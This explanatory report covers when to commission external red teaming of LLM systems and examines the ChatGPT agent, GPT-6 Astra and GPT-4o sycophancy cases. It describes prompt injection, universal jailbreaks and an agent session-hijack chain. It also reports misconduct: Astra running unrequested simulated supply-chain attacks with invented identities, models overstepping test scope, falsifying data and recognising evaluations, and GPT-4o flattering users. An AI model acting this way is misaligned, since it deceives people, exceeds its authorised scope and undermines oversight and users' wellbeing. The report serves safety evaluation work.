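# When to commission independent external red teaming of LLM systems

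## What outside red teaming is and what makes a new test necessary

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find harmful or insecure behaviour before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which one team played the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. The target here is an LLM system, meaning a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies) together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and user interface. The provider develops or supplies the model, and the deployer puts it into a product or service. They are often different companies, and either one's part of the system can contain a flaw.

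Providers and deployers usually attack their own systems first, and some also bring in outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has done so since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. External testing is slow and expensive, and it gives outsiders access to unreleased products, so hardly any organisation could do it after every change. Organisations therefore need to know which changes and events call for it.

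### Red teaming and its neighbours

Suppose a hotel chain runs an assistant that answers guests' questions and changes their bookings. A red team might post a hotel review containing hidden instructions and check whether the assistant, after reading it, sends the team another guest's details. This attack is a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's interest.

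A benchmark evaluation of the same assistant might ask it 500 fixed questions about cancellation rules and count the right answers. Red teaming can also be automated, but it searches for whatever makes the assistant fail instead of measuring performance on a set list. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, excludes red teaming for this reason and describes it as "adversarial probing" for vulnerabilities.

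In a penetration test, a security firm would try to break into the chain's booking database, perhaps through an unpatched login page, with permission and under agreed rules. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher and former penetration tester, told a workshop in October 2024 that penetration testers have settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that testers of AI systems have none, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker.

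A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. The hotel chain might pay a student who discovers that she can open other guests' bookings by changing a number in a web address. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that bounties covering AI systems often pay only for security flaws. The student might therefore earn nothing for reporting that the assistant gives dangerous medical advice.

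An audit checks whether an organisation follows stated rules or procedures. The hotel chain's auditor might ask for proof that a manager approved each new tool before the assistant received it, without ever using the assistant. Audits can also include testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of leading AI developers that would combine hands-on testing of models with interviews and company records.

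### External and independent

An external test is run by outside testers, meaning people or bodies that the tested organisation does not employ. How independent the test is depends on how free the testers are to choose methods and report findings without that organisation controlling the result. A fully external test can still have little independence, so it helps to ask separately who employs the testers, who pays them, who sets the scope and who may publish.

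OpenAI's terms show how the answers can differ. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with outside assessors of its models, whom it lists separately from its red teamers. OpenAI offers all of these assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the findings. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it released treat even the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential.

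SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, has published its own conditions. It chooses its methods, controls its analysis and write-up, and discloses whether it took a developer's money. A developer may see the report in advance and mark confidential business information, but may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio has tested unreleased OpenAI models, and its conditions are hard to reconcile on paper with OpenAI's terms, which require the company's written approval for publication. Both sets of terms may work well in practice, but anyone relying on such a report would want to know which set governed it.

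Payment can influence a tester even when the fee is fixed, because the tester may suspect that the next contract depends on a favorable result. Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring trouble in other industries. A company can also influence a test, less visibly, by setting its scope. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, because they know the model best, and the outside testers then narrow or widen the list.

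Sources use the term "third party" differently. Longpre and Appel reserve it for researchers who have no contract with the provider and call contracted testers "second-party", but OpenAI calls its contracted assessors third parties. Under the stricter definition, most testing that an organisation can commission is second-party.

### Levels of access

The problems testers can find depend on their access to the system. Many have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model. They may test the finished product or a version with some or all of its safeguards missing. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful output or action, such as refusal training, a filter or a monitor. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access, given here from the most protected to the least.

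| What the testers attack | What they can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | How all the safeguards work together, including monitoring and action against abusive accounts | The chance to fix a flaw before users meet it |
| An unreleased system with most safeguards | Whether refusals and some filters hold, before launch | Monitoring and enforcement that exist only in the live service |
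| An unreleased model with partial safeguards | Whether refusal training works, and what new abilities the model has | How safe the finished product will be |
| An unreleased model without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | How safe the finished product will be, and abilities that appear only after further training |

For dangerous subjects, providers sometimes train a "helpful-only" model to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI gave biology experts such a model to find out how much it could help a novice if every protection failed. This kind of test estimates the worst case but cannot show whether the protections work. Testing the protected product, however, may reveal little about what the model could do without them. Some testers also read the model's written reasoning or retrain it.

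A deployer has fewer options. The hotel chain can give testers access to its own instructions, tools and filters, but only the provider can give them the model without its safeguards.

### What outsiders add and what they cost

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for inviting outsiders. First, outsiders discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. Second, they find ways around existing safeguards. Red teamers of DALL-E found that "visual synonyms" bypassed the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. Third, some have knowledge that the company lacks, such as the scientists who judged laboratory protocols written by the o1 models, or testers who know the politics of a particular region. Fourth, an outside judgment is more credible because it reduces real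 or apparent conflicts of interest.

OpenAI chose these examples itself. They show that outsiders found real flaws, some in time to fix, but not that a larger or more varied internal team would have missed them. The credibility argument doesn't depend on that comparison, but it holds only to the extent that testers are free to report what they find.

The drawbacks are easier to document. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that the lightest of their four grades of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. That estimate is for examining a leading AI company, and testing one deployer's assistant is a smaller job. Ahmad and colleagues add that testers may suffer from prolonged contact with disturbing material, that a newly found attack can leak to people who will use it, and that early access gives testers an advantage in their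 own research or business.

Outside tests also carry a security risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had reported incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Some outside tests are deliberately run with lowered safeguards, which makes them informative but also makes containment important.

Some useful outside testing is done without a commission. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors, makes the case for people who test without a contract. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, a provider's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which exposes well-meaning researchers to legal action. Many researchers therefore report nothing, or tell only one company about a flaw that several companies' models share. The paper asks providers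 for a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. It also calls for a standard report form, bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws, and a central body to pass each report to every affected company.

The argument is persuasive on shared flaws, because a firm that tests only its own product has little reason to warn its competitors. But researchers without a contract seldom have access to an unreleased model, so their work cannot replace a commissioned test before launch. They can still tell an organisation that its last test is out of date.

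### What a result is evidence of

A red-team result is evidence about only one configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, data access and safeguards that the testers attacked, and about only the attacks they knew and had the resources to try. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget for a set of hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. The institute's red team also found a single attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and built custom software to carry the pattern through long exchanges. A team with less time or skill might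 have reported that the safeguards held, which would have been true only against weaker attackers.

Results also depend on the scoring rule. Red teams usually summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, and judges differ. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. It then applied eight scoring methods from that literature to the same outputs from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

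One attack in the study adds a machine-generated string of characters to a harmful request. By the human labels, it succeeded about equally often against both models, on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. One automatic classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, which would make Llama 2 more vulnerable, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which would make Llama 3 more vulnerable. Much of the gap in the moderation tool's rates was error, because the tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Other disagreements came from different definitions of harm. For an obviously absurd "fake news" story, some methods counted a success because the text sounded violent, while others treated it only as parody.

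The study is small, with human labels from a single author and requests only in English. The eight methods agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses to this attack, and all eight ranked a much stronger attack, which alters the model's internals to suppress refusals, far above it. Large differences therefore probably remain when the judge changes, but small ones may not. An organisation that hires a new testing firm and sees the attack success rate drop by two points can conclude little from the drop until someone rescores the old outputs by the new rule.

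### When an old result stops counting

An old test result still applies as long as the conditions it depended on stay roughly the same. Three kinds of change can invalidate it. The configuration may change, as when the hotel assistant gains the power to issue refunds. The users and the stakes may change while the software stays the same, for example if the chain offers the assistant to school groups and children start using it. Knowledge of attacks may also change without any change inside the company, because somebody publishes a new technique. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each conclusion to be accompanied by its assumptions and to expire when they no longer hold.

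An organisation needs triggers, which are events, thresholds or dates that oblige it to commission or repeat a test. These events include a new model, a new tool, an incident or a published attack. One developer's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a scheme for companies to describe their safety practices, mentions periodic red teaming as well as red teaming prompted by changes to infrastructure or application code and by "threat conditions".

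A threshold trigger prompts a new test when a measured quantity crosses a limit set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessment as particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with making biological weapons. A deployer can set thresholds for more ordinary quantities, such as the number of users or the largest refund the assistant may approve alone. A calendar trigger prompts a test on a set date. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after events such as releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for behaviour that changes from day to day.

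Each kind of trigger has a weakness. An event trigger fails if nobody notices the event, which is a real danger for a deployer whose provider changes the model remotely. Thresholds depend on measurements that the organisation usually makes itself. A scheduled test does not respond to recent events, but it does catch the slow build-up of new attack methods that no internal event would reveal. Some providers have begun to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with continuing access to its internal systems and need not wait for a trigger. Laws and codes of practice, especially in the European Union, impose their own triggers.

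Financial auditors have established ideas of what counts as material, but Brundage and colleagues find no such consensus for AI systems. Each organisation therefore has to decide how large a change requires a new outside test, preferably before an approaching launch date can bias the decision. A cheaper check can handle small changes. OpenAI turned its red teamers' attacks on DALL-E 3 into automated tests by having a language model write a larger set of prompts based on theirs. A regression test runs a fixed set of earlier attacks again after each change, and the hotel chain could use one whenever it rewords the assistant's instructions. A regression test is not enough when the assistant gains the power to issue refunds, because attackers then have something new to steal and none of the earlier attacks try to steal it.

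## High-risk launches: ChatGPT agent in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Launches are planned, unlike incidents or newly published attacks, so an organisation can book testers in advance. OpenAI brought in external testers for two launches that it considered unusually dangerous. It worried that ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, might help someone make a biological weapon, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was too good at hacking. The testers found serious problems in both. OpenAI fixed those in ChatGPT agent, although two of the worst seem to have been found only after release. Astra's problems were in the model's own behaviour, which is harder to fix, and OpenAI released it anyway.

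### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent could search many web pages, operate a browser, run code and read a user's files through links to services such as Google Drive. Earlier OpenAI products had offered research and browsing separately. With all these abilities in one product, a prompt injection on a web page could do more damage, for example by making the agent send out a private document it had just opened.

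OpenAI classed the launch of ChatGPT agent as high-risk because of biological risk. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold for models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's published account of the product's tests, risks and safeguards, the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. But its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several minor increases in ability could together carry a model across. It therefore applied the High safeguards as a precaution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised this decision in its *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

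A company that compares each launch only with the previous one may never commission external red teaming, because every step looks small. It can avoid this by comparing the new model with the last version that external testers examined.

Several groups then tested the agent, with very different access.

| Tester | What they attacked | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Helpful-only model | Eight staff, including about 10 hours of attacks by two virologists | More useful than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, where a task needed many sources |
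| Seven biosecurity experts | Helpful-only model | 3 to 5 hours | Near expert level on questions, weaker at carrying out tasks |
| 16 red teamers with relevant doctorates | Unreleased product with early safeguards | Not published | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | Product with safeguards | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial ways around the safeguards |
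| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Prototypes, with inside information about the safeguards | Four rounds, starting in May | Seven attacks that worked across many forbidden requests |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Early version, then the released product | July | Two security flaws that allowed a takeover of the agent's session |

SecureBio's results somewhat supported OpenAI's caution. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. The experts who tried the agent thought it could greatly speed up the work of graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

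During SecureBio's test, ChatGPT agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, and those scores may be poor evidence of how the product OpenAI released would perform. Commissioners should keep the configuration fixed during a test, or at least tell the testers when it changes.

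OpenAI also studied whether the protected product helped novices. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took quizzes about producing two dangerous agents, once with ordinary search engines and once with ChatGPT agent available as well. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell slightly, from 37.8% to 36.9%, on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect. The results make one unlikely, but they do not rule out a modest effect, which could explain the six-point rise on the first quiz.

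### What the government testers found

AISI had far more help than an ordinary attacker would have. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received unreleased versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI turned off certain protections when AISI wanted to attack one part of the system alone. The two teams met roughly once a week.

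AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. Its early rounds used o3 and an older set of safeguards. It found seven attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reported patching all seven and promised to give AISI the updated system for further testing.

The collaboration continued through the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described flaws in how OpenAI had assembled the product, where harmful material could enter or leave by routes that did not trigger moderation. Improving the model's refusals would not have closed those routes.

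The other outside testers had less inside information but still found weaknesses. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated the monitor might defeat much of the system. It nevertheless judged the agent harder to jailbreak on biological subjects than the other models it had tested comparably. OpenAI responded to the 16 worst submissions from its own recruits by changing the product or its moderation, or by deciding on review that its rules allowed the content. It did not publish how many submissions it handled each way.

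The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that once OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities testers found, readers could no longer tell how hard it would be to find another. That effort is a better measure of how many flaws remain than a list of repaired ones, which gives only a rough idea, and OpenAI later published some evidence on it. By the end of the most intensive period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full moderation system and set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, but an ordinary user who caused so many warnings would probably lose the account. In a separate trial, OpenAI sent two days of its red teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, and staff banned the accounts of everyone who had been active.

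CAISI, which worked on security instead of biology, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT agent. It at first believed that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The full sequence succeeded about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

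This attack required knowledge of both conventional hacking and language models, and a team with only one of these would probably have missed it. OpenAI's own measurements were a clue to where to look. Without the product's other defences, the model resisted 67% of attacks designed to make it fetch sensitive data and send it out through the browser. Operator, an earlier browsing product with fewer tools, had resisted 75% when it ran on o3.

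OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found within one business day of the report. CAISI had used early access to learn how the system was built, but it red-teamed the released product, so the flaws were probably in a live service for at least a short time. OpenAI could repair them quickly because they were in software that it ran itself, but a repair would not recover a dangerous laboratory protocol that a user had already copied.

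### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Astra quickly. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical. Two days later it began rolling the model out to selected organisations, with plans to include paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

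According to OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), the label means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Users of the version released in September could have it review code for security problems but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give trusted users more freedom later through a programme called Daybreak.

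A model like this needs safeguards before its public launch. OpenAI's framework requires them even when only its own staff use the model, because a capable hacking system can cause harm from inside the company. OpenAI had tightened its controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, constant monitoring that can alert a person to stop the work, and tests that the model had to pass before employees could use it. These were OpenAI's own checks, but outside testers might reasonably have been involved at this stage too.

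AISI simulated a situation that had already caused trouble. Models had attacked real open-source projects during security exercises, and AISI had found agents acting against real people and organisations in one of its own tests. In the simulation, Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

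AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise, looking in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people's programs depend on. In some runs, without being asked, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to gain their trust.

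OpenAI reported the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. A clear instruction evidently helps a great deal and takes almost no effort to add. But if the 0.4% rate held outside the simulation, an organisation that runs an agent thousands of times a day could not ignore it.

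AISI published its own account on 28 September, comparing Astra with earlier OpenAI models. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (the filters against hacking misuse) switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figure of 12% presumably differs because it came from a different set of runs or was counted differently. Neither figure estimates how often the released product would behave this way in ordinary use.

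The comparison with Sol is awkward for OpenAI, which had announced on launch day that Astra was better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had evidence for this from its own tests. In one, it gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and placed a second, forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol.

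Both sets of results may be right. AISI offered a different temptation in a different setting, and its measure depends on skill as well as willingness, because a weaker model might start an attack but fail to finish it. Still, a customer who relied on OpenAI's tests would have expected Astra to overstep less often than Sol, but it overstepped more often in AISI's simulation. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, notes that the internal findings support the claim that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tried, but do not establish that it will respect its scope everywhere. OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card on 9 September, six days after release.

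One weakness of AISI's result is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. The finding still matters because, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

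### Whether the results could have changed the release

OpenAI almost certainly knew AISI's main findings, including the simulated attacks, before 3 September, early enough to delay the release, restrict it further or ask for more tests. OpenAI did not publish the dates of the tests, but AISI used a pre-release version, and Socket was discussing the results within a week of the launch. The system card's list of later changes also includes no addition to the section on AISI.

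It is much less clear whether the findings changed anything. OpenAI monitors the released model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, but it credits this safeguard to its experience of running Astra internally, and it does not attribute any delay or restriction to AISI's tests. The launch-day summary leaves out AISI's findings, and the comparison with Sol became public 25 days after the rollout began. Customers who adopted Astra in the first week had to find AISI's other results in a very long document.

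Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had only three days with a near-final version of Astra. On two of those days, it had fast access and could see the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct gave no substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

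SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days for its evaluation but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the four days.

### What the companies promise before a launch

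Companies decide how much of this testing to allow. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework provides for outside tests of capabilities and safeguards when the company judges that a launch warrants them and suitable testers are available. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports, which outsiders review in some circumstances. These reviewers check the company's reasoning and may never attack the model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies mainly on the company's own early-warning tests and largely lets the company decide whether to use outsiders. None of the three policies guarantees testers a minimum number of days before release.

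This vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions. The researchers concluded that outsiders could hardly use such documents to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

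Low scores were to be expected, since a young industry was being judged by standards from much older ones. The scores also measure only written promises, and a company may do more than it has promised, as OpenAI probably did with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic has since replaced much of the policy behind its 34% score. But a company that adopted the best practice already found among its competitors on every point would score 54% by the study's calculation, three times the median. Most of these companies could therefore promise considerably more without inventing new practices.

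The consequences of leaving so much to discretion were already being publicly disputed in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that month, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

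The reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run overnight. It is weaker for tests by human attackers, who need time to learn how a system works and to learn from failed attempts. AISI needed four rounds to find its seven attacks on ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and CAISI first dismissed the flaws that it later turned into a working attack. A tester with three days would probably have stopped before reaching either result.

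Missing system cards also drew complaints that month. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that OpenAI did not plan to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the equivalent document. It told TechCrunch, for *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the document when the model became generally available.

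OpenAI's answer has some merit, since a model that adds no dangerous ability may not need new outside testing. But it relies on OpenAI's own judgment of what the model adds, and without a system card, outsiders have little to check that judgment against. Google's answer is harder to accept, because people outside the company were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk to them.

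Testers are still under pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often receive 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Some critics also object to concentrating tests just before a release. AISI had more time with ChatGPT agent because its work with OpenAI was continuous and not tied to a single launch date.

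### Which launches need an outside test first

Irreversible harm is the strongest reason to test before release. OpenAI could fix the flaws CAISI found in a day, and a company that expects only faults of this kind might reasonably launch to a small group and test while they use the product. That is unsafe if a single failure could give someone the means to make a weapon, or put malicious code into software that thousands of other programs copy. The same holds for a deployer at a smaller scale. The hotel chain's staff can apologise if its assistant gives a wrong answer about breakfast, but they cannot undo the disclosure if it sends one guest's address to another.

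Autonomy makes such harm more likely because a model's mistake may take effect while nobody is watching. Both OpenAI launches involved systems that took many steps alone, and testers made the most serious findings when they could follow those steps through a whole task. The same risk applies to the hotel assistant once it can issue refunds. The danger from Astra began when OpenAI first ran the model internally with tools, and testing it then would have given the company more time to respond.

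A new capability justifies external red teaming when it brings a model near the level at which misuse would cause severe harm. The developer should not wait for proof that the model has reached that level. OpenAI was unsure whether ChatGPT agent had reached it, and the tests it commissioned helped reduce that uncertainty. A modest improvement in writing or arithmetic doesn't need the same testing.

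Reach matters most in combination with the other features. A mistake that affects one user in a million is tolerable in a pilot with 200 people but almost certain to occur in a service with hundreds of millions. A staged rollout limits reach and leaves more time for testing, provided the company waits for the results before widening access. OpenAI planned to extend access from selected organisations to paying ChatGPT users within days, while AISI was still trying to work out what its most worrying result meant.

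## A model update that passed its own tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

A company must decide how closely to check each update to a widely used model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through excessive flattery or agreement.

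OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of its two published accounts. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

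### How several improvements produced a flatterer

OpenAI updates models like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reward accuracy or safety, and others reward answers that users like. The trained model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It was less sure about memory, which made flattery worse in some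 cases but perhaps not generally.

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward signal, but invented numbers can show how a modest adjustment might have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores honest criticism of a bad business plan one point above praise, while user ratings score praise two points above criticism. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, criticism scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, praise scores 0.2 points higher. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so the model could go from criticising bad plans to praising them.

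### The checks and the warning

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets before release, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. No evaluation used in launch decisions specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) points out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

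OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the training. A model trained on such ratings should do well on the test whether or not its answers have improved, so the good result was weak evidence of quality.

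The third check was what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought it felt slightly off. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had correctly diagnosed the problem before launch.

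OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers (Willison, 2025).

The update also went through safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly tested for harm by malicious users. OpenAI reserved internal and external red teaming for frontier models and for models that introduced risky new kinds of product. It reported no red teaming of this update, and under its own rules it had little reason to do any, because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle". The release notes of 25 April also described the changes to the model's responses as subtle.

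That description was a prediction of how the model would behave, and OpenAI used it to decide how thoroughly to check the model. If the prediction was wrong, the stronger review that might have corrected it would not happen.

### Whether outside red teaming would have helped

Outside testers would probably have noticed the flattery, since ordinary users noticed it in a weekend without training or special access. One user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Testers with no stake in the launch might have been more alarmed by such answers than staff who had watched the model's tone change gradually over many versions.

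It is less likely that their report would have stopped the release. People OpenAI employed for their judgment had already warned it, and it chose to rely on the numbers instead. An outside report would have been more evidence of the kind it had discounted. A written finding that the testers were free to publish would have been harder to dismiss, but OpenAI's contracts with assessors generally require its approval before they publish.

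A conventional red-teaming assignment might also have missed the sycophancy. Red teamers usually try to make a model break a rule, but here there was no attacker, there was often no forbidden content, and the person at risk was the user being flattered. Testers would have needed instructions to look for excessive agreement and a definition of how much was too much. US state attorneys general later demanded outside audits for sycophantic output, which would require the same definition.

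The case for outside testers is stronger for the version OpenAI went back to. Staff called that version, from late March, GG and the withdrawn one HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had been in use for a month without a comparable public outcry, although Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had.

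A few hours of attacks might not reveal this milder flattery, because it could do its damage over weeks, as a model repeatedly agrees with someone who is losing touch with reality. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporting does not establish that sycophancy caused these crises, or which version each person was using. But after the parents of a teenager who had died sued OpenAI in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

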